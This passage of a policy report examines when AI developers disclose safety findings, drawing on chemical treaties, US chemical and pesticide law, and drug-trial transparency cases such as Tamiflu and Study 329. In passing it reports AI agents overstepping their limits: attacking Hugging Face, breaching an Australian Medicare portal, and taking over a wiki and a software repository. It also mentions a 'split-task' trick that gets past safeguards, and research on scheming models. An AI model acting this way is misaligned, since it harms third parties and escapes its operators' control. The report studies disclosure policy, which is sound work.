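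Antitrust law can explain why developers are cautious about sharing findings with each other, but not why one would fail to warn a government or a victim, since neither is a competitor. It also hasn't stopped the Frontier Model Forum's members from agreeing to share information about vulnerabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers, but he was proposing joint limits on development, which go well beyond sharing findings. He also proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, which Anthropic could do without any agreement between competitors.

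### Distillation and the fear of rivals

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

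*US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes American officials as saying that the Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China's progress came from "self-reliance" and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. She also said that the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

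The dispute affects safety findings because their evidence often includes transcripts, which a rival could use for distillation. A report that quotes a few dozen transcripts would add almost nothing to the billions of tokens that the agencies described, but a complete set of evidence could add much more. After the most serious incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They probably total billions of tokens, including the models' reasoning. The fear of distillation is therefore a fair reason to keep such a collection from competitors, but not to withhold a summary or a few excerpts.

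American companies have the same worry about each other. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget.

Governments also doubt that rivals would keep an agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said of Chinese promises on AI that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). An account linked to Chinese state media demanded that the United States first show that its safety rules bind its own companies. The same article mentions Chinese concern after an American security firm found AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, China's main messaging app. Warning a rival about a flaw in its product can help the rival, but it also shows that someone abroad has been looking for weaknesses.

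Commercial pressure would remain even if governments reached an agreement. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the researcher Manoj Harjani points out that the proposed alert system does not involve the private sector and that companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

### Where rivals could still work together

Rivals have to reveal much less to cooperate on some kinds of safety work than on others. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds, asking of each whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They judge the first two kinds in the table to be less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than the last two.

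| Area | Main risks of cooperation | What can reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware or security; a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Checking only agreed claims; developing the tools in the open |
| Protocols: shared procedures and definitions | States or companies could shape a standard to favour themselves | Writing down only what all sides already know |
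| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | Partners could use it to build more capable models, or tamper with it | Choosing general software that reveals little about national systems |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Elicitation techniques could improve a rival's models; some tests draw on security secrets; joint tests can give partners privileged access | Keeping to less sensitive subjects, such as bias or false content |

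Verification is suitable because a method can confirm one claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over and photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the inspecting country learns little beyond what the treaty intends. Designing the checks can still expose secrets, since partners who develop a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know how those chips work.

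Protocols carry even less risk, because writing them involves recording existing knowledge and doesn't require access to anyone's models. But a protocol that contains only what both sides already know cannot give either side a new mitigation. Bucknall and colleagues did not include research on mitigations among the four areas, nor did they compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. Their ranking shows where rivals could start at low risk, which may not be where they would gain the most safety.

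Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which details. Such a protocol would also help with harder cases. The planned US-China channel still lacks a definition of an incident, and without one, developers can decide that an awkward event doesn't qualify.

### The reasons companies gave

Developers disclosed several incidents late or incompletely in 2025 and 2026. They seldom gave intellectual property as the reason.

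OpenAI acknowledges that it was late to tell Australia about its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. The company told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public.

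Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. That reason is fairly convincing for a company reviewing billions of runs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not have given the agency a short warning in August. He did not mention trade secrets, and OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon conceded it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

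Some of the delay happened inside the government, and a duty to share quickly is of limited use if the recipient is slow to notice reports. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed much more. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly the next day. On 26 August it published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a separate investigation the same day.

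Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, without payment, for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted, but it could remove any non-public information from what they published, except the general scope and terms of their work. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

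They mark one removal as made "for IP". It covered how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model that did most of the attacking. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so this reason is plausible. But the removal also affects other developers, who need to know whether their own training could produce the same behaviour. The investigators could not answer that question either, because they had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

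OpenAI gave a different reason, or none, for the other gaps. The investigators could not run the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asks why OpenAI limited the investigation to part of the incident and why it had not kept about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice.

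OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt that its researchers had given the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, asked the company why and got no answer. She found Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. This may be partly because Hugging Face was the victim and had no secret training method to protect in its account.

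In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The article adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into a software repository called RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them, but it gives no reason for those delays.

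The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened. It doesn't give a reason for the delays.

Developers have also released models before their safety reports were ready, or without one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Both companies based their explanations on how they classified the product, not on intellectual property.

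These cases probably understate the role of trade secrets, because they all became public, and a company that keeps a mitigation secret never has to explain why. Still, better protection for trade secrets would not have prevented most of the known delays. The companies were waiting for more facts, or had decided that the event or the model didn't call for a report.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks in the voluntary framework, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside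 the company, have no fixed deadline. A breach like the one in Australia could easily count as complex.

### What developers gain by publishing

Developers also publish a good deal of safety research. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company has tried to make its findings on misalignment public, and links to its studies of models that scheme or pick up broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training. The work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, included a training method for reducing it. Training on human feedback also began as open research, with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind publishing an influential version in 2017, years before anyone sold a chatbot that used it.

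Expert help is one thing developers get in return. OpenAI gave the American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to ChatGPT Agent. The institute's staff later found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker get past the product's protections, and told OpenAI about them so they could be fixed.

The Hugging Face investigation brought a similar benefit, as OpenAI says the work by METR and Redwood informed its own analysis. The outside investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, which is cheap for a large investigation that also makes the company's account more credible.

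Publishing first can also give a company influence over the rules. OpenAI has said it hopes its reporting framework will be a first step towards industry standards for disclosure. If regulators adopt something similar, OpenAI will already have procedures that fit.

In the example with five developers, such benefits would add to the 4 that the finder saves by sharing. If the benefits were worth more than 11, the finder would share the mitigation without being paid or forced to. Sharing like this is more likely when a finding reveals little about how to build a better model, or when the researchers have no product to protect. University researchers in the United States and China do share findings despite the rivalry between their countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and then kept that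 position, although most of those papers had no foreign co-author.

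## Which safety information do treaties bar from secrecy?

Several environmental treaties contain a non-confidentiality clause, which lists information that no one may withhold as confidential. The governments that negotiated these treaties faced a conflict much like the one over AI. Importing countries wanted to know what a chemical or modified organism could do to their people, while the companies that made it wanted to protect their formulas and processes. The treaties mostly keep information about harm open but let companies keep secret how they make the product.

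### A general rule or a list

The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and spread across borders. Article 9(5) sets a general rule that information on human or environmental health and safety "shall not be regarded as confidential". Governments that exchange other information must protect any confidential parts "as mutually agreed". The Minamata Convention, which covers mercury, repeats this almost word for word in Article 17(5) of the UK government's published text.

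The Rotterdam Convention uses a list instead. It covers trade in certain dangerous pesticides and in chemicals that a government has banned or severely restricted, and it lets importing countries decide whether to accept them. Article 14, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2004), names the items that are never confidential:

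- what governments report when they ban a chemical or have trouble with a pesticide, including its name, registry number, uses and properties
- the safety data sheet that exporters send with chemicals for use at work
- the expiry date
- precautionary measures, including the hazard classification, the nature of the risk and safety advice
- summary results of tests for harm to people and the environment

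The general rule covers kinds of information that nobody anticipated when writing the treaty, but it doesn't specify how much of a document counts as "information on health and safety". A government could read it as covering the whole report of a rat study, or only the finding that the rats fell ill. Rotterdam's list avoids this ambiguity by requiring only the summary to be open.

Parties to the Rotterdam Convention can add to the information that is never confidential without amending the treaty's articles. The details that governments must report are in an annex, and a change to the annex binds every party after a year unless that party objects. A change to the articles binds only the countries that ratify it. Because lists can go out of date, being able to update them through an annex would be useful for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

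The Rotterdam Convention's negotiators also had an easier task, because a chemical's name is seldom worth protecting by the time a government reports a ban. But findings about an AI model usually come before its release or while its developer is still earning money from it.

None of these clauses lets a country use its national law to keep safety information secret. Governments have more freedom over whether to share it. Under Stockholm, each country provides information to the public "within its capabilities", and under Rotterdam it facilitates exchange "as appropriate". *Information Exchange*, a guide by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, notes that Rotterdam sets no time limit for answering another country's request. The clauses also don't require companies to give their governments anything. They remove one reason for refusing to share a finding, but a treaty would need a separate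 duty to make anyone share it.

### How a company can contest disclosure

*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. A company that wants to export one may have to give the importing country a file about it, and Article 21 sets out how the country must treat confidential information in that file. The company marks what it considers confidential and must justify the marking if asked. If the importing country disagrees, it must consult the company, tell it the decision and offer an internal review before disclosing anything. The country may not use the information commercially without the company's written consent.

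A company can't claim confidentiality for four items: its name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and any emergency response plans. The EU has copied this list into its own rules for exporters.

The Cartagena Protocol relies on national law more than the chemical treaties do. Each country runs its own review and must protect foreign companies' secrets at least as well as it protects secrets about organisms produced at home. This guarantees little in countries where domestic protection is weak.

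If a company withdraws its application, the importing country must respect the confidentiality of its commercial information, including information the two sides disagree about keeping confidential. The list of four items applies "without prejudice" to this rule, so a company that withdraws can arguably keep even the risk summary secret. This is reasonable if the organism never enters the country. It would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer that found a serious flaw could withdraw its model from review and keep the finding secret, even though other developers' models might have the same flaw.

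### The rule inside one country

The United States has not ratified the Stockholm or Rotterdam conventions, but its Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 contains a similar rule. Companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the chemicals they make or import, and the agency must normally protect their trade secrets. Section 14 of the act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, removes that protection from health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market, that companies must test, or that companies must notify EPA about before making. The protection still covers any part of a study that reveals how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

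Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must disclose even a valid secret if that is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. In an emergency, doctors and first responders can get the information immediately and sign a confidentiality agreement afterwards. State and tribal governments can also see it if they have agreed to protect it. The act doesn't list foreign governments as recipients, so a country that signed a treaty on sharing AI safety findings would have to add them to a law like this one.

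The act has the same gap as the treaties. Edwards (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that the act "permits, but does not require" EPA to publish everything that isn't confidential. The agency has to publish information only when a specific provision requires it or someone asks for it.

### Excessive claims and the 2016 reform

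If nobody checks confidentiality claims, a company has little reason to limit them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. That figure includes long notices with only one claim, even if the claim was valid. The Environmental Protection Agency couldn't say how many claims were false, and it told GAO in 2005 that it didn't have the resources to challenge large numbers of them.

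The secrecy kept information from other officials as well as from competitors. In 1994, GAO found that EPA couldn't share much of its chemical data with state environmental officials who could have used it. Some states wanted the data to warn emergency crews about highly toxic substances at local plants. Governments exchanging AI findings would have the same trouble if every developer marked every page confidential and no institute had the staff to object.

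Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in 2016. The main changes were:

- **Justification:** A company must explain most claims when it submits the information. It has to state that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position and that rivals couldn't easily discover the secret by taking the product apart. An official of the company certifies that this is true.
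- **Review:** Within 90 days, EPA must decide all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims.
- **Expiry:** Protection ends after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. It can ask for extensions as often as it likes.
- **Bans:** If EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that the secrets about the banned uses no longer deserve protection.

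Companies still don't have to justify confidentiality claims for information about manufacturing processes, customers, sales or production volumes, and those claims don't expire after ten years. Congress seems to have assumed that such information is nearly always commercial and rarely about safety. This assumption is weaker for AI, because a training method can be both part of the manufacturing process and the cause of the hazard.

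EPA has found that many claims didn't qualify. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 23,079 reviewable cases received between June 2016 and October 2024. EPA approved every reviewed claim in 6,333 cases and denied every one in 2,846, so denials were 31% of the cases where all reviewed claims had the same outcome. That figure doesn't measure bad faith, because some companies may have had a real secret and failed to justify it properly. Most of the denied claims would probably have stood before 2016, when EPA seldom challenged any.

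The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, thinks EPA approves too many confidentiality claims. In one set of decisions that EDF examined, the agency approved 97.8% of claims in whole or in part. It gave the same one-sentence reason 608 times, saying that the submission met the legal requirements and the company had adequately justified its claims. Outsiders can't tell from that sentence what kind of information EPA was protecting or whether it was right to do so, which makes mandatory review much less useful.

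The expiry rule has only just taken effect. According to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), companies receive notice at least 60 days before a claim ends and must request an extension at least 30 days before it ends. If they don't, the agency may publish the information without further notice. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* confirms that the first claims have begun to expire, but it will take some time to learn how many companies renew them. A ten-year term may suit a chemical that stays on the market for decades, but it would protect an AI finding until well after the model it describes had gone out of use.

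### Hiding the name of the chemical

The identity of a chemical causes the most difficult disputes, and about half of the cases subject to review involved it. The exact molecule may be a company's whole invention, and a competitor that knows the structure can try to copy it. But a study showing that an unnamed substance causes cancer is of limited use to everyone else, because they can't tell whether they are handling it.

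As a compromise, the act lets a company keep a chemical's name secret if it supplies a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret part. EPA also gives the substance a public number, so readers can connect studies of the same chemical without knowing what it is. If the confidentiality claim later fails or expires, EPA has to link the number to the real name.

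Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows secret chemical identities to be masked in safety studies. Duvall (2018) argues that Congress meant to protect them while giving the public what it needs to evaluate the studies. EDF (2020) complained that EPA appeared not to be applying the exception for health and safety studies in its decisions at all. Both sides can find support in the text, which opens the studies to disclosure but protects molecular structures that disclose a manufacturing process.

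The 2024 judgment also decided what counts as a "health and safety study". EDF argued that the term covers the entire document a company submits. The court held that it covers the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it, so a company may black out its own name, the name of a laboratory it owns, and marketing or financial details. EDF objected that such details help readers judge a study's reliability, but Edwards replied that being useful to readers doesn't make information part of a study.

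The chemical industry won another part of the case, in which the court struck down EPA's requirement for firms that buy a chemical from its manufacturer and know only its public number. These firms had to claim confidentiality for an identity they didn't know, and EPA treated their silence as waiving it, so a customer could accidentally give up the manufacturer's secret. An AI treaty could easily create the same problem, since many companies build products on a frontier developer's model. If one of them reported the split-task flaw, its report shouldn't cancel the developer's rights in information the company never had.

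Masking is harder to defend for AI models than for chemicals. Competitors can't learn how to build a released model from its name, and people who use the model need to know that the warning applies to them. The name of an unreleased model, however, may reveal the developer's plans. Similarly, the act doesn't require companies to justify hiding a new chemical's identity when they notify EPA before the chemical goes on sale.

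### When disclosure requires compensation

The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) when a government that publishes a company's data may have to pay for them. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave EPA to sell its pesticides. It sued over a law that allowed EPA to publish such data and use them when assessing competitors' products.

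The Court held that a trade secret recognised by state law is property. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Disclosure destroys a trade secret, but the Court held that whether a disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected under the law in force when it handed over the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would disclosure require compensation? |
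|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA would not disclose data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if they were trade secrets |
| After 30 September 1978 | EPA could publish safety data, though generally not manufacturing processes | No |

In the middle period, the government explicitly promised secrecy and Monsanto relied on the promise. From October 1978, the company knew that EPA could publish its safety data but submitted them anyway, in return for permission to sell pesticides. The Court also refused to stop the disclosures in advance, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. So a government that breaks a promise of secrecy may owe compensation, but it can still disclose the data.

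According to a footnote in the judgment, if published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost sales are not a taking of a trade secret. Sales fall because customers value the product less, not because a competitor has gained an advantage. An American developer would therefore struggle to win compensation for a published warning that merely embarrassed the company. It would have a better case over a published mitigation that rivals could copy.

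The judgment gives governments a reason to announce the terms of sharing before they collect any findings. If a safety institute has promised a developer secrecy, a later treaty can't simply cancel that promise for information the institute already holds. Developers might argue that California has made such a promise by exempting incident reports from public records requests. New findings are easier to share because the government can tell developers from the start which parts it will disclose.

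But Monsanto's data earned it the government permission that pesticide makers need to sell their products, whereas American developers need no federal licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce, in this case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished this from permission to sell hazardous pesticides. A court could compare AI models with either raisins or pesticides. *Horne* concerned physical goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to secrets, but a duty to disclose would be legally safer if it came with a licence or some other benefit.

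American pesticide law also bars EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to pesticide producers that operate abroad unless the company consents. Members of the public can ask to see the safety data, but they must confirm that they are not acting for such a producer. The rule is meant to inform the public without giving the data to competitors, as is the TRIPS article on test data. It probably works better for a bulky file of pesticide studies than it would for an AI mitigation that someone could explain in a paragraph.

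### Does the chemical rule fit AI?

A safety data sheet can warn that a solvent damages the liver without revealing how the manufacturer makes it. The chemical treaties depend on being able to separate hazard information from trade secrets in this way. The same separation is possible for some of the five layers of an AI finding, but the table shows that publishing a finding can be dangerous even when it does no commercial harm.

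| Layer | Closest chemical equivalent | Can a company share it without revealing how it builds the product? | Danger from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hazard classification | Yes, in nearly every case | High if it describes an attack that still works |
| Evidence | Test results | Yes for a summary, less so for full transcripts | Transcripts can show attackers what to type |
| Test method | Laboratory protocol | Yes for general standards, often not for ways of drawing out a model's full ability | High for detailed methods of producing dangerous behaviour |
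| Mitigation | Safety advice or a safer manufacturing process | Only if it works without the training recipe | Usually low, though it can help attackers find a way around it |
| Underlying assets | Formula and manufacturing process | No | High, since anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards |

The Rotterdam Convention's wording suits evidence about AI better than the American act's. The act bars secrecy for the data behind a study as well as its conclusions. For a chemical, those data are mostly measurements of sick animals. For an AI model, they are the model's outputs, which a rival can use to train its own model through distillation. A summary could state how often the split-task trick worked, on which models and for what kinds of request, without giving a rival enough text to train on.

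Chemicals and AI differ more in their test methods. Chemists can publish a protocol for measuring toxicity because it doesn't make the substance more useful or more toxic, whereas a method that draws out an AI model's full ability can make the model both more useful and more dangerous.

Chemical law bars secrecy for some mitigations but not others. The Rotterdam Convention does not treat precautions as confidential, such as wearing gloves or ventilating a room, which people can take without knowing how a factory works. The AI equivalents are measures that a model's users can apply from outside the model, such as limiting who has access to it or reviewing a user's requests together. A training method that makes the model itself safer is closer to a cleaner manufacturing process, which the American act would protect even if it appeared in a safety study. A non-confidentiality clause copied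 from chemical law would therefore cover most warnings and some mitigations, but it would leave out many of the mitigations that other countries most need.

Publishing safety findings is a bigger difficulty than commercial secrecy. People can avoid a toxic chemical once they are warned about it, but they can't protect themselves from the split-task flaw in the same way, because the danger comes from someone else using the model. The chemical treaties hardly had to consider knowledge that helps an attacker, and Rotterdam excludes chemical weapons altogether. Stockholm's rule has no exception for such knowledge, so if an AI treaty copied its wording, governments would have to treat working attack instructions as open information, since instructions that reveal a safety flaw are information about safety.

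A government could instead warn that a safeguard fails on certain models, say how serious the failure is and what users should do, and leave out the steps that produce it. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can fix it, and publishing the full details is then much less dangerous. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have, and the attack may work on those for as long as anyone runs them. The people running those copies need the warning most, and the developer often doesn't know who they are.

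## What did drug companies have to disclose?

The Rotterdam Convention makes only a summary of a chemical's test results public. The history of two medicines shows what a summary can leave out. Drug companies must give regulators evidence that a product works and is acceptably safe. For decades, regulators kept most of this evidence secret because the companies considered it commercially confidential. Europe and Canada now publish much of it. Trial reports resemble the evidence layer of an AI safety finding.

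### From summary results to patient records

A company that wants one licence to sell a medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses the medicine and advises the European Commission. The clinical part of the application describes the trials at three levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews and summaries | The company's account of what all its trials showed | Whether the conclusions sound plausible |
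| Clinical study reports | The plan, methods and full results of each trial | Whether the trial measured what the company says it did |
| Patient-level data | Records of what happened to each participant | Whether the company described each harm correctly |

The levels differ greatly in size. The European Medicines Agency (2026) reports that overviews and summaries made up about 2% of the 2.44 million pages of clinical documents it published in 2025. Someone who sees only those pages has to trust the company's account of the rest.

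The application explains how the company makes the medicine in a separate part, which EMA doesn't publish. The dispute was mostly about the trials, because companies claimed secrecy for those too, sometimes for whole study reports. Patient-level data raise a further problem, because a participant's age, illness and hospital can identify them even without a name, and a company can't waive privacy on a patient's behalf.

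### The Tamiflu reports

Oseltamivir is an influenza medicine that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments stockpiled it for a pandemic, largely because they believed it would prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Britain's Department of Health spent £424 million on its stockpile, according to PharmaTimes' *MPs demand trial transparency after Tamiflu stockpile review*. Governments worldwide spent billions of dollars, according to Medical Xpress' *Effects of Tamiflu still uncertain, warn experts* (2012).

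Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool trial results to find out whether treatments work, had been reviewing this class of drugs since 1998. According to Payne's *Tamiflu* (2012), one of its reviewers, Tom Jefferson, asked Roche in September 2009 for the unpublished data behind an analysis it had supported. Roche wanted the reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement with a secrecy clause. They refused and left the unpublished trials out of their review (The Tyee, 2014). They wrote that, on the remaining evidence, Tamiflu might work no better than aspirin, and that they couldn't tell whether it reduced serious complications.

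On 8 December 2009, the day the review came out, Roche promised to send full study reports within days. More than two years later, another reviewer, Peter Doshi, said it had not supplied any. Roche maintained that it had given the reviewers enough information to do their work, which meant the company was deciding how much checking its own product needed. Fiona Godlee, the editor of the medical journal *The BMJ*, asked the body that approves treatments for England's health service to withdraw its approval of the drug until it had reviewed the full data.

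In April 2013, Roche gave in and agreed to release the reports of every Tamiflu trial it had sponsored, after editing them to protect patients' identities and its own "legitimate commercial interests", according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013).

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, worked from 107 study reports. These came from Roche, from EMA and from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a similar drug called zanamivir. Their main analysis covered 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, and 26 trials of zanamivir, with 14,628. They found that:

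- Adults who took Tamiflu began to feel better after 6.3 days instead of 7.
- The drug had no significant effect on hospital admissions, in adults or in children.
- About one adult in 100 avoided pneumonia, going by patients' own reports. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant.
- It made about one adult in 28 nauseous and caused vomiting in about one in 22.
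- Taken as a preventive, it spared about one person in 33 from influenza with symptoms, but it also caused psychiatric problems in about one in 94.

So secrecy had hidden how weak the evidence was for the main reason to stockpile Tamiflu. The trials didn't define pneumonia. The findings on the list are all about what the drug does to patients and wouldn't help a competitor manufacture it.

The reports did not prove that governments had wasted their money. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* supports stockpiling Tamiflu for severely ill patients, citing observational studies, which consistently suggest that the drug reduces deaths among them. Observational studies are weaker evidence than randomised trials, because the patients who got the drug may have differed from those who didn't, but no randomised trials could settle the question. A government that had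 read everything might still have bought Tamiflu, knowing that it was a gamble.

### Study 329

In the second case, researchers needed the patients' records as well as the study report. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015).

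The named authors contributed little to the text. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote the drafts from a summary of the study report. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use regulators had not approved.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial and came to the opposite conclusion. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 points with placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reanalysis also found more serious harm among those who took paroxetine, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

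*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains why the reanalysis needed patient-level data. The researchers obtained case report forms for 34% of the adolescents. Trial staff use these forms to record what happens to each participant. The researchers judged that the original analysis had miscategorized some events, using terms such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality. A full study report that used the same categories would have repeated the error.

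The team was not neutral, since one of its members, Jon Jureidini, had already published criticism of the trial. It also saw the forms for only about a third of the participants. The finding that the drug didn't work is more secure, because it doesn't depend on how anyone classified the adverse events.

The company explained its silence in a 1998 document that leaked in 2004. It advised staff to manage the release of the results to limit commercial damage, and said it would be commercially unacceptable to state that the drug had not been shown to work. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, this is a weak claim to secrecy, because the company was worried about customers learning the results rather than competitors copying them.

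New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its data on children. GSK has since had to post the results of all its trials online. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used those results to analyse every paroxetine trial that the company had sponsored. Flawed trials can distort research for a long time. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) was still testing how much older trials with unreliable data affected estimates of which drugs work.

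AI developers classify events too. A tester who marks a transcript as harmless, or an official who decides that a break-in was not a security incident, makes a judgement that the totals don't show. If a treaty gave other governments access only to summaries of test results, they would have to accept those judgements. They could check the judgements with a random sample of transcripts, which would be of little use for distillation.

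### How Europe opened the files

EMA used to presume that the documents in an application were confidential. In 2010 it dropped that presumption for medicines it had approved, according to *Europe’s drug regulator wins court backing for data transparency policy* (Dyer, 2020). Anyone could then ask for the documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents.

Two American companies sued in 2013 to stop EMA from releasing their study reports. AbbVie's reports covered Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, and InterMune's covered Esbriet, which treats a lung disease. A judge at the EU's General Court suspended both releases while the cases went on, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside a few months later. AbbVie withdrew in 2014 after agreeing with EMA on what to black out, and InterMune later dropped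 its case too, so the court never ruled in either case on whether a study report is a commercial secret.

EMA meanwhile decided to publish reports without waiting for requests. Its Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, covers applications submitted from January 2015 onwards. EMA publishes the reports after the decision on the medicine, and the first appeared in October 2016. Companies can propose to black out passages as commercially confidential, but they must justify each one, as Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* notes.

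Readers must accept terms of use that forbid them from using the reports to support an application for their own medicine. These terms have the same purpose as TRIPS Article 39.3. But the terms are hard to enforce against a company in a distant country, and they can't stop readers from learning from the reports.

### What a company has to prove

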